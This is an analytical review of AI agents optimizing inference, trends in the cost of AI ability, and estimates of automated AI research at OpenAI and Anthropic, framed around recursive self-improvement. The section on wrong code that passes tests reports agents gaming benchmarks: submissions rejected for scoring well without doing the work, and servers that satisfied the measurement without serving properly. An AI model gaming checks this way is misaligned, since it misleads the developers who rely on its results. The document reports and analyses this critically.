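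Four weeks before that post, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) relayed a report by *The Information* of a larger saving. Halving the cost would double capacity. Hess credits the discovery to OpenAI's engineers, and it is unclear how much of the work AI did. OpenAI's July post doesn't mention a halving, so the two announcements may not describe the same savings. If the halving includes GPT-5.6 Sol's gains of 1.25 to 1.44 times, other changes must have contributed a further factor of 1.4 to 1.6. If the model's gains came on top of the halving, capacity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's own gains are evidence that AI can complete the fourth step of the loop.

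NVIDIA's engineers also used agents to speed up vLLM for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (Yang, 2026) reports that this made generation 1.5 to 2 times as fast in most tests. The new code runs 13 kernels per layer instead of 23 and takes 69 microseconds instead of 130. For traffic from coding agents, Yang reports a speedup of up to 1.8 times for each user, but this compares 16 chips with 8, so it doesn't show that each chip serves more users.

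Together AI, which runs open models for customers, launched a product in November 2026 that uses agents to rewrite kernels. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports up to 3.7 times as many tokens per chip in the company's own tests. The gain over the company's hand-written kernels was much smaller. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports a 28% increase for a model with 1 billion parameters, from 1,649 to 2,118 tokens per second.

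### Weak and strong baselines

The size of a speedup depends heavily on the code it starts from. *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs* (Hong, 2026) reports that Hong's Autocomp, a tool that optimizes kernels for AI chips, sped up ordinary code much more than kernels that experts had already tuned. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, saw the same pattern with VibeServe, a system of agents that writes complete servers.

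| Work | Easier comparison | Harder comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues: kernels for NVIDIA chips | 11.2 times as fast as automatically compiled PyTorch code | 4.5 times as fast as the benchmark's optimized code |
| Hong: kernels for Google chips | Up to 4.37 times as fast as ordinary code | Up to 1.41 times as fast as production kernels |
| SyFI: complete servers | 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast in less common setups | No faster than vLLM and SGLang in a common setup |

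The two figures from Qu and colleagues describe the same kernels. About a fifth of extra speed in the larger figure comes from Amazon's chips, which ran at a higher clock rate than the benchmark's. The rest of the difference comes from the slower baseline.

A large AI developer has usually tuned its main serving software already, so comparisons against well-tuned software are the better guide to what it could gain. There is more room for improvement when a developer introduces a new model or chip, because experts haven't had time to tune the software for it.

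Agents can still beat very good human work. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write attention kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to Prakriya and colleagues, these kernels outperform those in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote an attention kernel for the older Hopper chips that was faster than cuDNN in 111 of 145 scenarios. Testing many scenarios matters because kernels tested on only a few input sizes often gain less in production.

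### Wrong code that passes the tests

Cheng and colleagues argue that AI is well suited to this research because a computer can easily check whether a program is faster and still correct. Speed is easy to measure, but the 2026 experiments show that correctness is much harder to check. A faulty kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. The kernels in Amazon's experiment also have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to read at the rate agents write them.

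Agents also find ways to score well without doing the intended work. SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of the submissions from its developers' own agents for this reason. Qu and colleagues also cite a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench, an older kernel benchmark, in which the measured speed of the best model's kernels fell from 1.43 times that of the reference code to 0.88 times. Some servers in InferenceBench also satisfied the measurement without properly doing the inference task. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which covers software optimization more broadly, therefore has experts verify speedups in addition to automatic checks.

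Some of the errors are unintentional and appear only in unusual conditions. One of Amazon's kernels passed all the official tests at 5.73 times the baseline speed, but its rounding errors grew too large on other input sizes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17 times. The search then continued from the corrected version and eventually reached 15.2 times, so the fix lowered the speedup only temporarily.

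Complete servers have more ways to fail. In ServerBench, Kimi K3's prefix cache worked when the model tested it with one long prompt, but the server crashed when the same text arrived again. A server written by Qwen3.8-Max stalled on a 315,000-token input because its admission rules left requests of some lengths waiting forever. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a setting that scored 2.99 in its own test, where traffic happened to be unusually light at the start, but the server scored 0.48 in the final test. Zhong and colleagues allowed one rerun after clearly anomalous failures like these and reported the better result, so their best scores are weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds on its first attempt.

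One such error could cost a developer with a billion users more than the optimization saves. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools that check the kernels GPT-5.6 Sol writes, including a tool that checks for errors in calculations with decimal numbers.

### The work left to people

People did none of the kernel search in Amazon's final run, but they built the early system, approved repairs to it, decided which kernels to submit and moved agents to the problems where the team was close to first place. In the expert-placement experiment, researchers chose the problem and wrote the simulator. Cheng and colleagues surveyed about 30 doctoral students and found that the two stages their method automates, designing algorithms and evaluating them, take about 40% of the time in a typical project.

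Human guidance during the search may matter less. SyFI entered two agents in the same category of a 2026 kernel-writing contest. The fully autonomous agent came first, and the one that worked with people came second.

The human-designed software that directs the agents affects their results. Prakriya and colleagues gave one agent the same tools and information as the others but let it choose its own targets. It gained 14% on average in 12 hours, compared with 26% to 33% when the software chose the targets. The agent tended to switch to another part of the system when a problem became difficult. It eventually reached 30% in all four runs, but this took 16 to 30 hours.

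Human review increasingly limits production use. Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change, and Yang reports that agents at NVIDIA now write kernels much faster than people can review and maintain them. Running more copies of these agents would increase the review backlog unless AI also takes over reviewing.

### No measured second round

None of these experiments or companies has shown that a first round of gains caused a second. A developer could test for this by running the same search twice on the same chips, once with the old serving software and once with the improved version. A positive result would require the search with the improved software to make more progress because more agents fit on the chips.

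In most of the experiments, the agents did not benefit from the savings they found. The agents in ServerBench improved servers for small open models, not for the models they ran on. AlphaEvolve is closer to a feedback loop because it runs on Gemini (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, but that saving is too small to trace to any later discovery.

OpenAI comes closest to reporting a loop in which one gain leads to another, because GPT-5.6 Sol made its own serving cheaper. The company calls inference optimization a "continuous feedback loop", meaning that engineers measure the system, change it and check the result. It says the model speeds up every part of this process and expects optimizations to come faster, but it doesn't report a later gain that depended on the first. In a small PERFOPT-Bench test, further rounds of optimization seemed to bring further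 gains, but those rounds were additional attempts at the same tasks, and cheaper inference didn't make them possible.

Two results give some evidence of how much additional agents would find. In Arbor, three agents working in parallel gained 33.4%, compared with 30.1% for the best single-agent method, and used about three times as many tokens. At Amazon, the first 2% of the kernels that the agents tested delivered 81% of the total improvement. Later attempts on the same problems still helped, but far less per attempt.

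Amazon's agents also spent much of their time waiting for chips to test their code on. Early in the run, the chips were only about 13% busy because each agent reserved one while its code was still compiling. After engineers moved the compiling elsewhere and made a few other changes, the same number of agents tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same chips. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does, but they haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

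Testing a whole server takes even longer than testing a kernel. Arbor's full benchmark runs for up to an hour after each change, so agents that optimize inference can't always run quick experiments. *DuoDiscover*, a 2026 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, aims to remove this bottleneck by having agents develop faster substitute tests along with the optimizations. According to Prakriya and colleagues, these tests score candidates 22 times as fast as the real ones. That would let the same chips test the ideas of many more agents, if the substitute tests also catch changes like the one that doubled a kernel's speed but cut the server's output by 38%.

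## How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to run

AI companies rarely disclose what their models cost to run, so researchers mostly use prices to study how fast inference efficiency improves across the industry. Their estimates of the yearly price fall range from about 10% to 900-fold, largely because the studies measure different things.

### From prices to efficiency

To measure how fast the price falls, researchers usually choose a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. If they then remove the part of the fall that comes from cheaper chips, the rest roughly shows how much less computing the same ability requires.

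One common benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for $0.50. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12, less than 1/300 of GPT-4's price.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI fitted trends to lists like this one for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all performance levels and benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

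### An estimate of about threefold a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much lower figure. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of taking the whole test, which can rise even when tokens get cheaper. They then fitted this equation:

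log(cost of the test) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain or lose. The key number is b₂, the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

Gundlach and colleagues' main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. Some of this could reflect competition between sellers, so they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, leaving sellers little room for a markup. The cost then fell 4.6-fold a year. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they assumed that the same hardware performance gets 30% cheaper each year, which gives their estimate of a 3.22-fold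 yearly fall (4.6 × 0.7).

The 90% interval is wide, from 1.54 to 6.75, because only 35 prices remain in this sample. At the central estimate, the same chips could run twice as many copies of a model with a given level of ability every seven months. Doubling would take 19 months at the low end of the interval and a little over four months at the high end. The tenfold yearly gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse used in their population forecast is above the interval.

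The estimate depends heavily on leaving out models that earlier models had already beaten. If all 72 prices for open-weight models are included, the yearly factor is 0.85, so a given score became slightly more expensive after the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the extra models were built for other goals, such as speed. Leaving them out makes sense here, because a developer choosing a model for its own research agents would also skip the inefficient ones. But it also removes the models that show no progress, which pushes the estimate up.

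SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, is the benchmark closest to research work, but it gives the least information. The filtered sample has only 13 prices for it, with too few from open-weight models to analyze those separately. Across all models, the hardware-adjusted estimate is that the cost fell 3.3-fold a year, but the interval runs from 0.48 to 22.5, so the cost may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues also had no historical prices for cached input, so they used current ones. Cached context made up 60% of the cost in the coding sessions from TraceLab, so a change in its price would have a large effect on the total.

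### Why the estimates differ so much

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between their results and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Its data also began earlier, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. And it had far fewer models for each benchmark, so a single very cheap one could change a trend considerably.

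How fast the cost falls also depends on the level of ability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Epoch AI found a similar difference between new and old levels in its newer work. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an average fall of 13-fold a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

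Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the fast early fall in price is only that premium disappearing. In their most striking example, an OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell more than 700-fold, but that level of ability was new in January 2025, so the starting price may have included such a premium.

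Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, while the price of the same model fell by only about 10%. The quality-adjusted figure depends on the choice of benchmarks, some of which may be contaminated, meaning that their questions appeared in the models' training data. When Zhu excluded the suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate of decline shifted by two-thirds.

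| Study | What it tracks | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Lowest price per token for a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold | 1 to 4 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score on open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Zhu | Market prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
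| Zhu | Price of the same model | 1.1-fold | 7 years |

Only the figure from Gundlach and colleagues excludes cheaper hardware. Removing the same hardware trend from Roodman and Bye's 13-fold would leave about 9-fold.

These differences greatly affect how quickly an AI workforce would grow. Chan and colleagues write that, once AI does all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce 100-fold over "months or years". This would take about two years at 9-fold a year, four at 3.2-fold, and more than ten at the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether the condition for self-sustaining growth holds.

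### Which price falls add research workers

A price can fall because serving optimizations let the seller run the same model with less computing. This directly increases the number of AI research workers that a fixed amount of computing can run.

Price data mostly miss these savings, because companies usually don't change the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a proprietary model in their dataset. If OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20% and kept its prices the same, the savings would not appear in any price index. Zhu's 10% a year is therefore a poor guide to how fast serving improves.

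A more direct estimate comes from measuring how much work chips can do. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit calculations, grew 2.6-fold, so the capacity to run agents per unit of computing rose about 1.8-fold. Some of that increase may come from hardware, since newer chips can have faster memory or better support for 4-bit numbers, which a count of 8-bit calculations leaves out.

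Another possibility is that a smaller model has caught up with an older, larger one. Every cheaper entry in the GPT-4 example was a different model. Developers can make a capable small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the overall cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and lists smaller models among the causes, along with cheaper serving, better chips and shorter reasoning.

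Smaller models add research workers too, but only with the older model's ability. If a developer needs its best model to design experiments, a cheaper model that matches last year's won't help with that, though it might take over simpler jobs such as reading logs. The developer also has to train the small model first, so these savings take longer to arrive than those from a better kernel.

An equal score doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, either. According to the same Epoch AI article, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. One of the 3-bit models that Kim tested would have counted as nearly equal to the original in a price study based on competition mathematics, although it did much worse on long software tasks.

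Finally, competition may lead sellers to accept thinner profit margins. This can lower prices a lot, but it adds no research workers at an AI developer, because a developer that runs its own models pays the cost of running them, whatever it charges customers. On the mathematics benchmark in *The Price of Progress*, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year for all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. If competition explains the whole difference, it cut prices 2.5-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 1.2-fold.

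When chips get cheaper, a developer can buy more of them for the same money. This can enlarge the AI workforce, but it doesn't increase the number of copies that existing hardware can run.

### Evidence from training

Researchers often compare these rates with the much longer record of training efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. This is close to the 3.2-fold estimate from prices, but it is weaker support than it looks because the two studies measure different things and later work has made the training figure harder to interpret.

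Ho and colleagues' trend implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements that worked equally well at every scale accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

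Two changes made up 88% of the gains that the study reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the benefits of both grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the type in use today. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it.

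The measured efficiency of training may have risen largely because developers kept making their training runs bigger. This matters for a feedback loop that runs on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers could find excellent algorithms but gain little from them until the developer had more chips.

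The evidence for this is still thin. An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress points out that the largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 100,000 times less computing power than the training runs to which the study extends its results. It also argues that much of the historical gain came from better training data, which the experiments didn't test. Existing estimates of training progress run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, too wide a range to narrow down the estimates based on prices.

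This problem affects small models that match older ones more than it affects serving optimizations, because the small models depend on progress in training and serving optimizations don't require a larger training run.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The cost of a research task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the agent uses. Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens on a task at $5 per million, for a total of $10. A year later, tokens cost $1 per million, but the developer has switched to a new model that reasons for longer, tries more approaches and uses 20 million tokens. The task now costs $20. If the prices reflect computing costs, the same chips can handle only half as many tasks, even though each token costs a fifth as much.

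Whether the developer is worse off depends on what the extra tokens achieve. If the old agent succeeded on one attempt in five and the new one always succeeds, the cost of a finished task has fallen from $50 to $20. If the old agent was already good enough, the developer can keep using it at the new token price and pay $2.

In recent data, the cost per task has held steady or risen as models improved. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast, so roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending.

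The number of tokens needed to reach a fixed level of ability can also fall. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's article on the inference cost burden, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about 3-fold because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token.

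A developer that gives its research to the newest model at its longest reasoning setting may therefore get fewer but more capable workers from the same chips each year. The falling cost of a fixed level of ability adds workers only for the parts of the research that a cheaper model can already do.

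## How many AI researchers the chips could support, and how many run today

If an AI system could do everything a human AI researcher does and ran as cheaply as today's models, one leading developer's chips could run millions of copies of it. Such a company probably has thousands of agents doing research now.

### Twenty million researchers on paper

Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes:

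AI researchers = tokens per day / tokens per researcher-day = 10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The ten trillion tokens a day are for OpenAI alone. The figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues think the estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be off by a factor of ten either way, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. For comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

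The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 Epoch AI article that estimates OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first uses OpenAI's computing power for running its models, which then equaled about 480,000 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip. If those chips reach 5% to 30% of their top speed, they can do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second uses usage data and gives a similar number. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter more for customers who connect their own software brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day.

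Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gives OpenAI 80 million digital workers. The second is based on the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically used on a software task that takes a person an hour, and gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

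Rougher estimates by other people give similar numbers. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 480,000 chips running all day would replace about 2.9 million workers. This is weak confirmation, since Milkweed also relies on RE-Bench. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that each writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week.

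### What the 20 million assumes

The estimate assumes that an AI with expert-level research ability would cost no more to run than current models, but no such AI exists yet, so its running cost is a guess. The RE-Bench figure is how much the models wrote during their runs, whether or not they matched a human expert. An AI that matches the experts may have to reason for much longer. If it needed 50 million tokens for a day of research, the same division would give 200,000 researchers.

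Running 20 million AI researchers would also take all of OpenAI's inference, leaving none for ChatGPT or any other product. If research got 20%, the cap in Davidson's growth model, there would be 4 million. At 2%, there would be 400,000.

Research agents' long contexts would also reduce the number of tokens the chips generate, because the caches for those contexts fill the chips' memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method doesn't model this directly.

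Newer hardware raises the number of AI researchers the chips could support. The chip count dates from autumn 2025, and OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Even a correct count of AI researchers wouldn't be enough to work out the speed of research, because many of them would repeat each other's work.

### Three agents per researcher

The best public figures on actual use are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one.

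An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so the ratio means 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. That is about one agent running around the clock for every member of staff. If the research organisation had 2,000 people (a made-up number to show the scale), its agents would work 6,200 agent-workdays each day, about a three-thousandth of the 20 million.

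Some researchers use agents far more than others. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference per day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures use OpenAI's list prices for customers, and the company's own cost is presumably lower.

### The same division with real bills

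We can check the figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day against these bills. OpenAI doesn't break them down, so the table applies the cost shares from the coding sessions in TraceLab to a $600 day at GPT-5's launch prices. In those sessions, cached input made up 60% of the cost and output 11%, which leaves 29% for new input.

| Part of the bill | Cost | Price per million tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
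| Cached input | $360 | $0.125 | 2.9 billion |
| New input | $174 | $1.25 | 139 million |
| Output | $66 | $10 | 6.6 million |

A median researcher's agents would thus write 6.6 million tokens a day, 13 times the RE-Bench figure. Dividing ten trillion by 6.6 million gives 1.5 million workers, just below the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range. The agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile would write 77 million tokens a day, which reduces the number of workers to 130,000.

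Even these numbers are too high, because they leave out the cost of reading, which is 89% of the bill. One way to include it is to put a price on the whole capacity. Ten trillion output tokens a day at $10 per million are worth $100 million. That pays for about 170,000 workers at $600 each per day, or about 14,000 at $7,000. This estimate works only if prices are roughly proportional to the computing each kind of token takes.

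| What counts as one worker's day | Output tokens, or their equivalent | Workers supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 42 million |
| A run on RE-Bench | 500,000 | 20 million |
| An agent writing 100 tokens per second | 2.9 million | 3.5 million |
| A $600 day, output only | 6.6 million | 1.5 million |
| A $600 day, whole bill | 60 million | 170,000 |
| A $7,000 day, output only | 77 million | 130,000 |
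| A $7,000 day, whole bill | 700 million | 14,000 |

The estimate of 170,000 workers depends on the token price used. OpenAI's researchers use newer models than GPT-5. If those models cost three times as much per token, $600 buys a third as many tokens, so the chips can support three times as many workers. Three times as many chips would triple the number again, to 1.5 million, which is still below the published range.

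It is also unclear how much research $600 buys. If the agents double what a researcher gets done in a day, $600 pays for one researcher-equivalent, and 170,000 is the right count. If they increase it by only a tenth, a researcher-equivalent costs $6,000, and the chips support 17,000.

The cost per agent is easier to estimate. If a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average across everyone is at least $940. Dividing that by 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $300 for each eight hours of agent work. At that rate, $100 million a day would pay for at most 330,000 agents. The true number is probably lower, since many researchers must use well over these minimums.

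### Why runtime isn't research output

OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help, so the 3.1 agent-workdays don't show that AI now does three quarters of the company's research. Over the six months before OpenAI's September post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out cases where the result was uncertain.

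Runtime can also rise without more work getting done. OpenAI's data on how many agents a researcher runs at once include subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its job, and eWeek reports that the figure of 3.1 workdays includes them too. If one agent splits an hour's work among five subagents that each take an hour, runtime rises fivefold or more. Waiting could also inflate the figure. The four agents in *Athanor* were working only about 9% of the time. If OpenAI's runtime includes waits that long, the agents are active for only about a quarter of a workday out of the 3.1.

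Faster serving has the opposite effect. An agent that generates tokens twice as fast may need less runtime to finish the same job. A developer that speeds up its agents could therefore get more research done while this measure falls.

OpenAI's other data suggest that the agents are useful, mainly for the more routine parts of research. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work and found large increases in coding, technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew a lot.

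Even a real gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments still take computing power and time. Estimates of the difference vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. The post puts the figure at around eight in another group's forecasting model, and interprets a statement by Anthropic as implying about forty.

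### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic measures the share of work that AI does, not the number of agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. The paper's other two measurements cover how well people can oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power.

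A share of work is closer to research output than runtime is, because an agent that waits or duplicates effort doesn't raise it. But the share depends on how Anthropic defines a piece of work and high-level supervision. Anthropic also measured its own share, though it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check it.

Cheaper inference probably explains little of this rise. At the 3.2-fold yearly rate from *The Price of Progress*, inference would have become about 1.6 times as efficient in those five months, while the share grew 26-fold. Running more copies of an agent also doesn't reduce the close supervision each copy needs. Better models, or more trust in them, are more likely causes.

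Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extends the trend to project that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. With so few months of data, this projection depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

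### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done the most thorough outside study of a developer's research so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

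METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

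The speed-up estimate of 1.9 depends on which models are in the data. According to Mowshowitz, it was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

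METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments too, and some of the gain then comes from the computing. Tadepalli uses this formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

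software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute both double, so does progress. If only labor doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, a little under half the gain from doubling both. This doesn't contradict METR's point about training compute, because Tadepalli is discussing the compute researchers use to test ideas. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of that compute it added.

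Redaction is the main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too.

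In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The access still revealed that the private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

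Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of access. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey about model use. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had previously found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### What no developer has published

No AI developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, has published how much each of cheaper inference, more chips and better models contributed to the growth in research agents. A count of agents can't separate these causes, because it also rises when new chips arrive or when better models lead the developer to give research a larger share of its computing.

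OpenAI's agent runtime per human workday more than tripled between the end of May and mid-August 2026, and its figures fit very different explanations for this growth. The serving improvements to GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI announced in July increased capacity by a factor of perhaps 1.25 to 1.44. If the research share stayed the same and all of this gain arrived in that period, a further factor of more than two must have come from something else. But if the halving of costs that *The Information* reported in June was in addition to these improvements, savings could have reached a factor of 2.9 and accounted for nearly all the growth.

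Cheaper inference may have had almost nothing to do with the growth in agent use. In January, the median researcher barely used agents. A chip shortage is very unlikely to have been the reason, because OpenAI was already generating trillions of tokens a day for its customers. More likely, the agents weren't yet good enough to be worth using all day, or researchers hadn't got into the habit of using them. Cheaper inference adds workers only once researchers want more agents than the chips can run, and nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI has reached that point.

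METR's 80% figure doesn't help here either, because it covers everything AI contributes to Anthropic's research, whether from more agents or more capable ones.

### Proposed reporting metrics

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI developers. These would include how a company divides its research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI workers; what fraction of research contributions AI produces; and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes disclosure of how much research each company automates.

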